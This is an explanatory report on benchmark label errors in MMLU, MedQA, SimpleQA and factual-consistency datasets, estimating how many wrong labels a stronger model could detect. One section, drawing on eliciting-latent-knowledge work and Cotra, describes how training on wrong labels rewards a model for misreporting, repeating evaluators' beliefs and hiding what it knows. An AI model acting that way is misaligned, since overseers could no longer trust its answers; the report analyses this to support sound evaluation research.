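# How often factual labels are wrong in ways a stronger model could detect

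## What a detectable label error is and how its rate is measured

In machine learning, a label is the answer that a dataset records as correct for a question. Developers use labels to train and score AI models. The labels come from people or from weaker models, and some are wrong. For example, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test of general and professional knowledge, has a virology question about how to prevent outbreaks of Ebola, and the recorded answer is to send the American army to West Africa. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, list it among the errors they found when they rechecked part of the test by hand. They suspect that many of the wrong virology answers were introduced when a textbook's exercises were converted into data. A current frontier model can easily answer a question like this one, so its correct answer is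 marked wrong.

The Ebola label is a detectable label error because the recorded answer is wrong and the stronger model's answer is right. Labels for short factual questions also contain such errors. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) presents a cleaned set of 1,000 of these questions, built partly because OpenAI's original set, SimpleQA, had noisy and incorrect labels. The number of detectable errors affects training as well as test scores, because a model that learns from wrong labels is rewarded for repeating their mistakes, even where it could have given the right answer.

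### Label errors, ill-posed items and grader errors

The supervisor, or labeller, is the person or model whose answers count as correct. The answer key is the set of labels that a scorer compares with a model's answers. When a capable model's answer differs from the key, the error may be in the model's answer or in the test.

A label error is a wrong recorded answer to a well-posed question, as in the Ebola question. An ill-posed item has no single right answer, because the question is ambiguous, inconsistent or missing something the reader needs. Gema and colleagues found an econometrics question that begins by referring to "equation 16" but doesn't include the equation. They also found a formal-logic question whose key marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as incorrect. The two formulas are equivalent, so the recorded answer is right but so is a second option, and a model can't use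 logic to determine which of the two the key contains.

A grader error occurs when the answer key is correct but the scoring program marks a model's correct answer wrong. According to *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an expert re-grading of physics tests, this happens mainly when rule-based programs fail to recognise a correct formula written in an equivalent form. Faulty scoring software can outweigh other sources of error. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, describe a cybersecurity test whose software cut off a model's output at the first line break, before the model had given an answer. Fixing that and the related settings raised the model's score by 85.9 percentage points without changing any labels.

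Many audits combine several of these faults into one total. The 6.49% that Gema and colleagues estimate for MMLU includes unclear questions, unclear options, and questions with no correct option or several, as well as wrong keys. Combining them does little harm when the goal is a clean test. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised fifteen popular benchmarks to minimise both label errors and ambiguity, since both make scores less reliable. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), which examines tests of whether a statement fits the evidence, puts corrected labels in one dataset and ambiguous examples in another.

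Separating wrong keys from other flaws can change the measured error rate by a large factor. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to judge the answer keys of 612 medical exam questions. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, re-examined every flagged question, and 125 remained flagged. Only 22 of these had a plainly wrong key, and another 3 had an answer that has since become outdated. In 37, a different option was as defensible as the recorded one, and 63 were ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Counting all 125 as label errors would therefore give five times as many as the audit found, even with the outdated answers included. Models did the audit and clinicians have not yet reviewed the flags, so the exact split may change.

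### Three rates and a worked example

Three quantities describe how a model's answers relate to a set of labels:

- The error rate, e, is the share of all labels that are wrong.
- The detection share, d, is the share of wrong labels on which the stronger model has the right answer.
- The false disagreement rate, f, is the share of correct labels with which the stronger model disagrees.

Detectable label errors then make up e × d of all labels. The model also disagrees with some correct labels, which make up (1 − e) × f of the total. Leaving aside cases where the label and the model are wrong in different ways, the model disagrees with this share of all labels:

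e × d + (1 − e) × f

As an example, a set of 10,000 labels might have e = 6.5%, d = 70% and f = 3%. This error rate is close to the published figure for MMLU, which is high for label errors alone because it includes ill-posed items. The other two values are only illustrative. With these values, 650 labels are wrong, and the model has the right answer on 455 of them, so about 4.6% of all labels are detectably wrong. The model also disagrees with about 280 of the 9,350 correct labels, which brings its disagreements to roughly 735, or 7.4% of all labels. About 62% of those disagreements are label errors, even though the model is less than two percentage points more accurate than the labeller overall.

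That last percentage can easily fall because correct labels far outnumber wrong ones. A small rise in f adds many false alarms, and when e is small, there are few wrong labels to find.

| e | d | f | Detectably wrong labels | Labels the model disagrees with | Label errors among the disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | 70% | 3% | 4.6% | 7.4% | 62% |
| 6.5% | 70% | 10% | 4.6% | 13.9% | 33% |
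| 6.5% | 90% | 1% | 5.9% | 6.8% | 86% |
| 1% | 70% | 3% | 0.7% | 3.7% | 19% |

The formula ignores the 195 wrong labels on which the model is also wrong. On a true-or-false question, the model must then give the same wrong answer as the labeller, so they don't disagree. With more options, it can give a different wrong answer. If it did so on all 195, it would disagree with about 9.3% of labels and be right in only 49% of those disagreements. Grader errors cause a similar distortion because each one looks like a disagreement with a correct label, which raises f.

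Results from real checks of disagreements vary about as widely as the figures in the table. *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* (2026) covers a task in which a model matches names in a document to entries in a database. Where the model and the recorded label pointed to different entries, two other models acting as judges found the recorded label wrong in 65.0% of sampled cases for one system and 63.3% for another. No human checked these verdicts, and the similarity of these rates to the 62% above is a coincidence. In cybersecurity, Berriche and colleagues flagged 1,140 questions on which most models disagreed with the key, and an automated checker with web search examined 998 of them. It confirmed only 238 (23.8%) as label errors and dismissed 653 as false alarms.

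### What each kind of audit can estimate

To estimate e, an auditor can re-annotate a random sample of questions, which means labeling them again with more care or expertise. The main advantage of this method is that the choice of questions does not depend on any model's answers. With 1,000 questions and a true error rate of 6.5%, the 95% margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points either way. The same sample gives a much less precise estimate of d because it contains only about 65 wrong labels. An observed detection share of 70% would have a margin of about 11 points.

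Re-annotation is also only as reliable as the second group of labellers. Gema and colleagues had three annotators check the same questions in five error-prone subjects. Agreement on whether a question contained an error ranged from 0.64 to 1.0 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If the second labellers know no more than the first, they will accept the same mistakes, which may be the ones a stronger model would catch, and the estimate of e will be too low.

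A less labor-intensive method has people check only the labels that conflict with a model's predictions. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied it to ten widely used image, text and audio test sets. They trained a classifier for each set, flagged the labels that conflicted most with its predictions, and showed each flagged example to five crowdworkers. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags, and the confirmed errors made up at least 3.3% of labels across the ten sets.

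That result is a lower bound on e under the auditors' definition of an error, because nobody checked the labels the classifier agreed with. The definition is broad. For ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, the workers rejected 2,916 of 50,000 labels, or 5.8%. In 1,428 of those cases, a majority preferred the classifier's alternative. In the rest, they thought that both labels applied, or neither did, or they could not agree. The 1,428 cases are the closest to detectable label errors, and they make up 2.9% of the set, half the 5.8% that the workers rejected.

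This design misses any error that the model shares with the labeller. Such errors may not be rare, since a model may have learned the same misconception from its training text or memorised the wrong key. Gema and colleagues suspect memorisation in a few MMLU subjects, where models matched the key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. Adding more models helps less if they tend to make the same errors. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared the answers of three models on a multiple-choice test about images. When two of them both differed from the key, they chose the same option in 64–74% of cases, against 26–27% when the auditors shuffled answers across questions. Although some of that agreement will come from questions where the models are right and the key is wrong, agreement among three models should not be counted as three independent pieces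 of evidence.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested several other ways of flagging suspect questions on a set of school mathematics problems in which people had already marked the invalid ones, and none of the methods found them all.

The most misleading rates come from selection on model failure, where an auditor checks, or a test builder keeps, only the questions on which models were marked wrong. In the worked example, keeping only those questions would raise the share of bad labels from 6.5% to about 62%. The medical audit by Nananukul and Kejriwal found a similar effect within one collection of 3,076 questions. It mixed three groups of questions and hid from the auditor which group each came from. Flags survived on 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve tested models had missed (61%), on 60 of the 445 over which the four leading models disagreed (13%),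 and on none of 60 drawn from those that every model had solved.

Finding no errors in a sample of 60 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate of almost 5%. There were 1,448 questions that all twelve models had solved, so around 70 of these could still be faulty. A language model auditor might also accept a wrong key that twelve other language models had agreed with.

### Why wrong labels reward misreporting

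Suppose developers train a model to match the labels. On e × d of the examples, the model scores higher by giving the labeller's answer than by giving the one its own knowledge supports. In the worked example, a model that predicted the labeller perfectly would score 7.4 percentage points higher than one that always gave its own best answer. About 2.8 of those points come from questions where the labeller is right and the model would have been wrong. The other 4.6 come from questions where the model is rewarded for repeating the labeller's false answer when it could have given the correct one.

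*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with a security system guarding a diamond. One part of the system predicts what a camera will show. A second part, the reporter, learns to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in place, using labels from people who watch the video. The developers want a "direct translator", a reporter that puts the system's own understanding of events into human terms, but they might get a "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the video would conclude. If a thief fools the labeller by tampering with the camera, training penalises the direct translator for giving the true answer but does not penalise the human simulator, which repeats the labeller's mistake. Any mistake in the labels therefore favours the human simulator.

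Cotra argued in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) that training by human feedback creates the same incentive. When evaluators are wrong and the model could correct them, an honest answer predictably earns less reward than one that matches what they already believe. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training a model in the 1400s. If the model discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would earn more reward by hiding the fact. Cotra thinks a few such cases are enough to make the best-scoring overall strategy one of pleasing the evaluators and watching for occasions when pleasing them requires dishonesty.

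One reply is that a low rate of wrong labels may act as harmless noise. Northcutt and colleagues note a common belief among researchers that deep learning is naturally robust to noisy labels, and for purely random errors there is a simple reason to expect it. Take true-or-false questions, and suppose that slips of the pen flip each label with probability e, whatever the question is about. Truthful answers match the labels at a rate of 1 − e. A model that departs from the truth on a share s of the questions, without knowing where the slips fell, can expect to match only

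1 − e − s × (1 − 2e)

At e = 6.5%, each departure loses 0.87 of a mark on average. Copying an error is still rewarded on individual examples, but a model can't earn that reward with any general way of answering, because nothing in a question shows that its label is wrong. It could only memorise the wrong labels one by one.

Systematic errors are different because a model can predict them. Suppose 65 of 1,000 labels are again wrong, but all the errors fall within one topic of 80 questions, about which the labellers share a misconception. A model that repeats the misconception throughout the topic matches 65 of the 80 labels, while a truthful model matches 15. Misreporting now gains 50 marks, although the overall error rate is still 6.5%. For true-or-false questions, misreporting can gain marks when wrong labels outnumber right ones within some class of questions that the model can recognise.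 One cannot tell from the average error rate whether such a class exists.

Northcutt and colleagues concluded from human checks of image datasets that the labelling mistakes were mainly systematic. For example, a tiger is more likely to be labelled "cheetah" than "CD player". They also found that larger classifiers reproduced these mistakes more than smaller ones did, scoring better on the mislabelled images against the original labels and worse against the corrected ones. Those classifiers had little information besides the labels, so the result may not apply to a language model that has learned the facts from elsewhere. But it is evidence against the idea that greater capability alone keeps a model from repeating its labeller's mistakes. Test sets of factual questions contain both systematic and random errors. Errors caused by an outdated medical guideline follow a pattern a model could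 learn, but an answer key that lists C where the source gave B, as happens in MMLU, does not. The reward for misreporting is therefore at most e × d, and a model can gain only part of that by following a general rule.

People disagree about how much smaller it would have to be. Some have suggested to Cotra that honesty is an especially natural or simple strategy, so training might settle on it even if it earned slightly less reward. Cotra thinks it is brittle to bet that training will be strong enough to produce a transformative model but too weak to find the better-scoring strategy. Christiano and colleagues take a middle position. They point out that training could produce the human simulator even from perfect labels, since both kinds of reporter would then score the same. But if a training method favoured the honest reporter when the labels were perfect, it would still do so with a small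 amount of error. They also suggest a more forgiving scoring method that penalises an answer only when a person is confident that it is worse than an alternative, so that only the labeller's confident mistakes do damage.

In their illustration, if 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, any error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be safe, because the training set would probably contain no errors. The worked example has 455 detectable errors in 10,000 labels. An audit that records only whether each label is wrong, and not why, cannot show how many of those errors follow a pattern that a model could learn.

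## Errors in MMLU and other general-knowledge tests

The 2021 survey by Northcutt and colleagues, which put the average error rate of ten test sets at 3.3% or more, dealt mostly with images. The rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to 10.12% for QuickDraw (sketches). Many of the rejected labels had no agreed replacement. For IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, crowdworkers rejected 725 of 25,000 labels (2.9%). A majority preferred the opposite label for 173 of these (0.7% of all labels), and the workers could not agree on the other 552.

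All of these rates are lower bounds. For ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues also measured how many errors the crowdworkers' check had missed. Experts examined 1,000 photographs that the classifier had not flagged, one from each category, and rejected 16% of the labels. They spent 67 seconds on each label, compared with five seconds for the crowdworkers. Since the classifier had left 89% of the photographs unflagged, the full error rate is closer to 20% than to the 6% that the crowdworkers confirmed.

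In more than half of the newly rejected cases, the experts thought that two labels applied. They preferred the classifier's alternative for only 3.2% of the unflagged photographs, against 17.7% of the flagged ones. But there are so many unflagged photographs that their correctable errors account for about 2.8% of all ImageNet labels, compared with 1.9% for those in the flagged photographs. An auditor who checks only the labels that a model disputes would therefore miss more than half of the correctable errors.

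### Re-annotating 5,700 MMLU questions

MMLU consists of 14,042 four-option questions that students helped collect from free online sources, with little record of how they did it. To check the questions, Gema and colleagues drew 100 at random from each of the 57 subjects. Fourteen of the paper's authors re-annotated these 5,700 questions to make the MMLU-Redux dataset.

The annotators first searched the web for an exact copy of each question. If they found one, they compared the test's answer key with the answer in the source, though they could overrule both. Otherwise they looked for evidence in textbooks, government websites and similar sources. They then checked four things in order: whether the question was clear, whether the options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the key named that option. They classified each faulty question by the first check it failed.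 A question that was both unclear and wrongly keyed therefore counts only as unclear, so the share of wrong keys may be slightly too low.

| Fault | Share of MMLU | Share of all faults | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% | 38% | A question on ageing refers to "this chapter's Senior View" |
| Several correct answers | 1.54% | 24% | A macroeconomics question lists the right answer twice |
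| Wrong key | 1.42% | 22% | Someone copied a statistics answer wrongly from its source website |
| No correct answer | 0.62% | 10% | A psychology option reads 0.42 where the source had 0.12 |
| Unclear options | 0.44% | 7% | An astronomy option reads 1016 where the source had 10 to the power 16 |

Together these make up the 6.49%. Only the wrong keys are strictly label errors, so the label error rate is 1.42%, or about 200 questions in the whole test. Questions with no correct option are a borderline case, because the recorded answer is wrong but there is no right one for a model to choose. Including them would raise the rate to 2.04%.

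The 6.49% depends heavily on one subject, professional law, which has 1,534 questions, or 11% of the test. The annotators found faults in 18 of the 100 law questions they sampled. At that rate, about 276 law questions are faulty, out of roughly 911 faulty questions in all of MMLU. Eleven of the 18 had more than one correct answer, in some cases probably because the question didn't say which jurisdiction it concerned, as many of the law questions don't. A rough calculation from the published counts gives a 95% margin of error of about ±0.9 percentage points for the 6.49%, most of it due to the small law sample, and about ±0.4 points for the 1.42%.

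Wrong answer keys are concentrated in two subjects, virology and college chemistry, which account for 54 of the 107 wrong keys in the sample but make up less than 2% of MMLU. In virology, 57 of the 100 sampled questions were faulty, and 33 of those had a wrong key. College chemistry had 21 wrong keys. The estimated rate of wrong keys in the rest of the test is about 0.9%, and the annotators found none in 29 subjects.

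This clustering affects whether a model could gain marks by learning to repeat the errors. Any model can recognise virology questions, and their answer keys are unusually unreliable. Even so, sound questions outnumber wrong keys by 43 to 33, so a model would do better by answering virology questions truthfully, unless it could tell which questions had wrong keys and which wrong option each key listed.

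### A wrong key in college chemistry

One of the chemistry errors, which *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* prints in full, is easy to trace. The question is about carbon-13 nuclei, which behave like tiny magnets. Their polarisation, p, measures how far they line up with the magnetic field of a spectrometer. It starts at 1 and decays towards an equilibrium value, p_eq, with a time constant T1 of 5.0 seconds. The question asks how long p takes to fall to twice its equilibrium value in a 600 MHz spectrometer at 298 K. MMLU offers these options:

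- A: a formula, p(t) = [p(0) − p_eq] exp(−t/T1) + p_eq
- B: 72.0 s
- C: 56.6 s
- D: 12.7 s

The recorded answer is B. To check it, put p(0) = 1 and p(t) = 2p_eq into the formula:

2p_eq = (1 − p_eq) exp(−t/T1) + p_eq

Solving for t gives

t = T1 × ln[(1 − p_eq)/p_eq]

The equilibrium polarisation is approximately hν/2kT, where h is Planck's constant, k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and ν is the resonance frequency of the nuclei. The "600 MHz" in the spectrometer's name is the resonance frequency of hydrogen. Carbon-13 resonates at about a quarter of that frequency, 151 MHz, so p_eq is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. The logarithm is then 11.3, and t is 5.0 × 11.3, or 56.6 seconds, so the right answer is C.

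Option A is a hint that belongs to the question. During conversion, it took the first answer position and moved every answer down by one, but the key still pointed to the second position, where 56.6 s had been. Gema and colleagues found that this often happened to chemistry questions that ran over several lines, and that the original fourth option disappeared as a result.

A model that works through the physics chooses C and is marked wrong, so this is a detectable label error. The error is also more predictable than it looks, because the stray formula is visible in the options and a model trained on enough similar questions could learn to pick the option just above the right one. Other wrong keys have no such cue. In one computer security question, the task is to pick which of confidentiality, availability, correctness and integrity is not a classic security property. The answer is correctness,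 but the key lists availability, and nothing in the wording would help a model predict that.

### How many of MMLU's wrong keys a model would catch

Gema and colleagues showed GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B each question with its options and recorded answer, and asked them to label the question "ok" or "not ok". The models did poorly at finding the faulty questions. When given some examples and told to reason step by step, Claude 3 Opus found 49% of them, the most of any model that worked without outside material. Llama 3 70B found 25% with the same prompt.

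Adding five retrieved passages of text to each question raised the best recall (the share of faults found) to 84%, again for Claude 3 Opus. But its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are right, was only 28 out of 100, which implies that about five in six of its flags were false alarms. Recall also varied by subject. With examples and step-by-step reasoning, Claude 3 Opus found 44 of the 57 faulty virology questions but only 6 of the 25 in college chemistry.

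None of these figures estimates d, the detection share. More than three-quarters of the faults in MMLU are not wrong keys, and a model that can see the recorded answer may agree with it even when it is wrong. The detection share depends on the answer a model gives without seeing the key. A model might well calculate 56.6 seconds on its own, yet accept 72.0 when asked to check it.

For copying errors, d can be estimated indirectly. If these errors occurred regardless of a question's difficulty, a model should give the right answer about as often on questions with copying errors as on sound ones. Gema and colleagues report scores for ten leading models of 2024. The models scored 55–60% on virology as a whole but 86–93% on the virology questions that the annotators judged sound, which suggests a d of around 90% for virology's wrong keys. In college chemistry, the same models scored 64–76% on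 the sound questions, which suggests a d of about 70%.

If those values are typical, the best models of 2024 could have detected errors in 1.0% to 1.3% of all MMLU labels. The share is probably closer to 1.3% for a more accurate model. Both figures are well below the 4.6% in the earlier worked example, which used the full 6.5% as its error rate. With e = 1.42%, d = 90% and f = 3%, only about 30% of the model's disagreements with the answer key would be label errors.

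The estimate could be too high if models have memorised some of the wrong keys, or if some wrong keys reflect a common misconception and not a copying error. Counting the models' answers on the wrongly keyed questions would be better, but the published scores don't allow that, and some of them conflict. GPT-4 Turbo's score of 76% on the 75 sound chemistry questions means it matched the key on 57 of them, but its score of 53% on all 100 chemistry questions means it matched the key on only 53 in total.

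The annotators may also have missed some errors. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* lists an MMLU econometrics question about what a parsimonious model is. The recorded answer is that it "includes too many variables", the opposite of the truth. Gema and colleagues reviewed 100 of the 114 econometrics questions and recorded no wrong keys. Either this question was one of the 14 they didn't sample, or they missed the error.

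These errors can also carry over into later tests. Gema and colleagues note that some remain in MMLU-Pro, a harder test made partly from MMLU's questions.

### Why 84% of flagged questions is not an error rate

Some much higher percentages come from audits that looked specifically for bad questions. For *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, a Stanford University team collected the results of between 40 and 91 language models on each of nine benchmarks, including several MMLU subjects, and flagged questions with odd patterns of right and wrong answers. Up to 84% of the flagged questions had real flaws.

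The method assumes that a benchmark mainly measures one underlying ability, so models that do well on the rest of the test should also tend to do better on any given question. A wrong answer key can reverse this, because strong models give the right answer and are marked wrong, while weaker ones sometimes choose the option in the key. The team calculated each question's average correlation with all the others, using a measure designed for right-or-wrong results. They sent the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark to reviewers, such as two licensed medical professionals for the medical tests and a native speaker for a set of Thai exams.

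The highest rate for any benchmark was 84%, or 42 flawed questions out of the 50 reviewed. Since the reviewers saw only the most suspicious questions, this rate measures how well the flagging worked and is weak evidence about the other questions. Forty-two flaws would be 17% of the study's 252-question clinical knowledge set, but only 0.7% of the 5,693 prompts in AIR-Bench, a safety test that the team also examined. Both would be minimum rates, since nobody reviewed the remaining questions.

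The 84% includes ambiguous questions and grader errors as well as wrong keys, and these can be hard to tell apart. One algebra question defines an operation on whole numbers by a*b = a + b + 1 and asks for the inverse of a. The identity element is −1, because a + (−1) + 1 = a, so the inverse b must satisfy a + b + 1 = −1, which gives b = −2 − a. The recorded answer is "(2+a)*-1". This equals the correct −2 − a if the star means ordinary multiplication, but a + 2 under the question's own definition. The reviewers counted this as an incorrect key, but one could as easily call it badly written. A strong model would probably guess the intended meaning and be marked correct, so the error would do little to reward misreporting.

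A smaller check in the same study comes closer to the true rate because its questions were not chosen for looking suspicious. The team had OpenAI's o1 model and human reviewers go through the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. About 30 were invalid, 28 of them because of grader errors, one because it was ambiguous and one because its key was wrong. In one case, the scoring program accepted "$7" as a total price but rejected "$7.00", although the question gave prices to two decimal places. The label error rate was therefore only about 1%, even though about 30% of the questions were invalid. With only one wrong key in the sample, the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

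### Physicians' relabelling of MedQA

MedQA is a set of questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam. In *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, Saab, Tu and colleagues (2024) evaluated Med-Gemini, a version of Google's Gemini model adapted for medicine, and had physicians relabel all 1,273 MedQA test questions. At least three US physicians answered each question, judged the recorded answer and noted any missing information, such as a figure or a laboratory result. The researchers then repeatedly drew committees of three from each question's raters and counted a fault when all three agreed on it.

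On average, 3.8% of the questions lacked information, 2.9% had a likely label error and 0.7% were ambiguous. The label error rate is about twice that of MMLU, but the physicians had relevant expertise and may have caught more errors. The error rate for medical questions also depends partly on how much agreement is required, and there is no obvious threshold between a majority and unanimity at which an answer becomes wrong. When the researchers required only two of the three committee members to agree, they discarded up to 20.9% of the questions as uncertain.

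The scores in the paper also give a rough upper limit on d. Med-Gemini matched 91.1% of the original keys, so it disagreed with about 113 of them. When Saab and colleagues removed about 85 questions with missing information or label errors, its score rose to 91.8%. It disagreed with about 97 keys on the remaining 1,188 questions, so 16 of its disagreements were among the 85 removed. About 37 of the 85 had label errors. Even if all 16 disagreements were on those 37, the model contradicted the wrong key in at most 43% of cases. The limit stays below half after allowing for the stated uncertainty in the 91.8%.

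That is much lower than the 70–90% suggested for MMLU's copying errors, even though the model matched the key on more than 90% of the questions and could search the web. Its training may be one reason. The researchers had the model write out its reasoning on MedQA's training questions, discarded any that led to a different answer from the recorded one, and trained the model on the rest. If the training and test keys contain the same kinds of mistake, this would teach the model to reproduce them.

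Other explanations are less troubling. Saab and colleagues suspected that some of the answers were out of date, and a model trained mostly on older medical text might have learned the same outdated answers. Some of the supposed label errors may also be the physicians' own mistakes, since they agreed less often on label errors (87.6%) than on missing information (94%) or ambiguity (94.6%). The published totals can't distinguish between these explanations, but they are a reason not to assume that an accurate model will disagree with most wrong labels.

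### Short factual answers in SimpleQA

SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010, without multiple-choice options. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built the test's 4,326 questions. One annotator wrote a question and an answer, with a link to a supporting web page. A second annotator answered the question without seeing the first answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched and the annotators had found sources on at least two different websites.

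A third annotator then answered 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and an automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. Wei and colleagues read all 56 and found that the grader had rejected a correct answer in 15 cases. The annotator had answered incompletely in 7, for instance by giving only a year when the question also asked for the month, and had contradicted their own source in 6. The remaining 28 questions had a real problem, so the researchers estimate an error rate of about 3%. Only half of the disagreements with the answer key therefore came from problems in the data, even though the annotator could look things up.

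Most of the 28 questions appear to be ill-posed rather than mislabeled. The most common problems were ambiguity, conflicting sources and more than one right answer. For example, two reputable websites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the same exhibition in both 2014 and 2015, so a question about the year has two right answers. The researchers don't report how many questions had wrong answer keys, but the share must be lower than the 2.8% that had any problem.

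This check may also have missed errors that came from Wikipedia, which was a source for about 3,500 of the questions. If a Wikipedia page has a fact wrong, three annotators who consult it will all agree on the wrong answer. A more capable model might detect the error from what it learned elsewhere, but it might also have learned the error from Wikipedia.

When Haas and colleagues made SimpleQA Verified, they first cut the set to 1,218 questions, mainly by dropping near-duplicates, rebalancing topics and leaving out questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their content. They then compared the original sources with the results of several models that could search the web. They dropped 101 questions that were clearly ambiguous or had conflicting answers, and another 44 whose numerical answers differed too much between sources. These 145 questions made up 11.9% of the 1,218,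 about four times the original estimate.

The two figures measure different things. A conflict between sources doesn't mean that the key is wrong, and the 11.9% leaves out any answers that the team corrected without dropping the question. The way the team selected questions also raised the 11.9%. Whenever they had to choose between similar questions in the earlier steps, they preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered "incorrectly". Such questions are more likely to have wrong keys. The original set has a milder version of the same bias, because its writers kept a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models had failed it.

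Some of the disagreements came from the grading rules. The original grader required numbers to match the key to the last digit, so it rejected 2,111,532 as the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 when the key was 2,111,578. Haas and colleagues replaced such keys with acceptable ranges, which raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions. The gain equals about 20 questions, a share of the set similar to the 2.8% with faulty data in the original check.

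SimpleQA's questions are so obscure that a model's disagreement with the answer key is weak evidence of an error in the key. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 55% on the original set without web search, so it failed to match the key on roughly 45% of questions. Even if it correctly answered all of the 2.8% of questions that have a problem, they would make up only about 6% of its mismatches. If the questions with wrong keys are no harder than the others, its d would also be only around 55%.

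Haas and colleagues report that models with search tools score nearly perfectly on SimpleQA Verified, which suggests that d is much higher and f much lower when a model can look up the answer. However, part of this agreement between models and labels comes from how the questions were selected, because the team had used models with web search to decide which ones to keep.

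## Crowdworkers' judgements of whether statements are true

The labels in MMLU and SimpleQA are answers to questions. Another common kind of label marks whether a statement is true, or whether a particular text supports it. Researchers use these labels to train and test programs that catch factual errors in language models' output, and people who rate chatbot answers make the same judgement less explicitly. These labels are usually binary, so a model that disagrees with a wrong label on a well-posed item must be right.

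*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) gives a detailed count of label errors in four datasets from TRUE, a benchmark that puts eleven older datasets into one format. Each example has a source text, a second text, and a label for whether the second is factually consistent with the first. A true statement that goes beyond the source counts as inconsistent, so the labels don't measure truth in general.

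### Rechecking four datasets

Nahum and colleagues drew 160 examples from each of the four datasets, or 640 in all. MNBM contains model-written summaries of news articles, and BEGIN contains chatbot replies that should draw on a given passage, typically from Wikipedia. VitaminC pairs claims with sentences from before or after a Wikipedia edit. PAWS contains pairs of sentences that share most of their words but may differ in meaning.

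GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 judged every example under four differently worded prompts. In each run, the researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to each label. They averaged these probabilities across the eight runs, took the more probable label as the models' joint answer, and used its average probability as a measure of confidence.

Two of the paper's authors, acting as experts, then relabelled the examples on which the models' joint answer differed from the original label, however confident the models were. They worked separately, without seeing either label, and then discussed their disagreements. The researchers kept the original labels that the models agreed with, without checking them.

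| Dataset | Labels the models disputed | Share of disputed labels that were wrong | Wrong labels as a share of all | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | 39.4% | 43% | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| BEGIN | 34.4% | 62% | 21.2% | 15.8% |
| VitaminC | 17.5% | 46% | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| PAWS | 22.5% | 28% | 6.2% | 3.0% |

These percentages imply that 84 of the 640 labels (13.1%) were wrong. The experts rechecked only labels that the models had rejected, so all 84 are detectable errors and the percentages estimate e × d. Nahum and colleagues call them error rates, but the true error rate is higher by an unknown amount.

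The experts upheld the other 98 disputed labels. The models thus disagreed with about 18% of the labels that count as correct, so f was far higher than the 3% in the earlier worked example. By the same counts, the original labels were right on 87% of the examples and the models on 85%. The models could still correct about one label in eight, because they and the labellers made different mistakes. A model can therefore be marked wrong for correct answers well before it is more accurate overall than its supervisor.

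Many of the errors look like simple lapses. One BEGIN passage describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. The reply "She is the nominee in 2016" was labelled "inconsistent", although the models gave a 98% probability that it was consistent. In a PAWS example, the source mentions David's "twin Charles" and the supposed paraphrase changes this to his "twin father". The paraphrase was labelled consistent, although the models gave that a 4% probability.

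Nahum and colleagues found that experts sided with the models more often when the models were more confident. Above 95% confidence, more than two-thirds of the disputed labels were wrong. The researchers therefore suggest flagging only confident disagreements when experts' time is short. This misses some errors, since the experts also found wrong labels at confidence levels where the models were usually mistaken.

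### Crowd, expert and model labels

Untrained crowdworkers did not produce most of these errors. For MNBM and BEGIN, three annotators trained in two pilot studies labelled each example by majority vote. Five annotators labelled the PAWS pairs. In VitaminC, most labels follow from how the annotators wrote the claims. The original annotators also agreed fairly well, at about 0.7 on kappa or a similar scale for the first three datasets, yet BEGIN had the highest rate of wrong labels.

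Nahum and colleagues tested ordinary crowdworkers by hiring people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Three workers labelled each of 400 examples and wrote a short explanation. Workers needed at least 50 approved tasks and a 97% approval rate, which are typical requirements for the site. The researchers rejected 1,163 of the 2,363 submissions (49.2%), mainly for meaningless explanations, copied text or explanations that contradicted the label.

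The remaining labels were still poor. Agreement was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.07. By majority vote, the workers called 75.8% of the examples consistent, compared with about 37% in the original labels. Even when all three workers called an example consistent, both the original and the corrected label were "inconsistent" 37.9% of the time. Workers who completed more tasks were more accurate, but most stopped after a few.

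The experts also missed problems when they worked alone. They agreed on 75.7% of the examples they labelled before their discussion and on 93.2% afterwards. Of the labels they changed, 69% went from "consistent" to "inconsistent", typically because one expert had noticed a problem that the other had overlooked.

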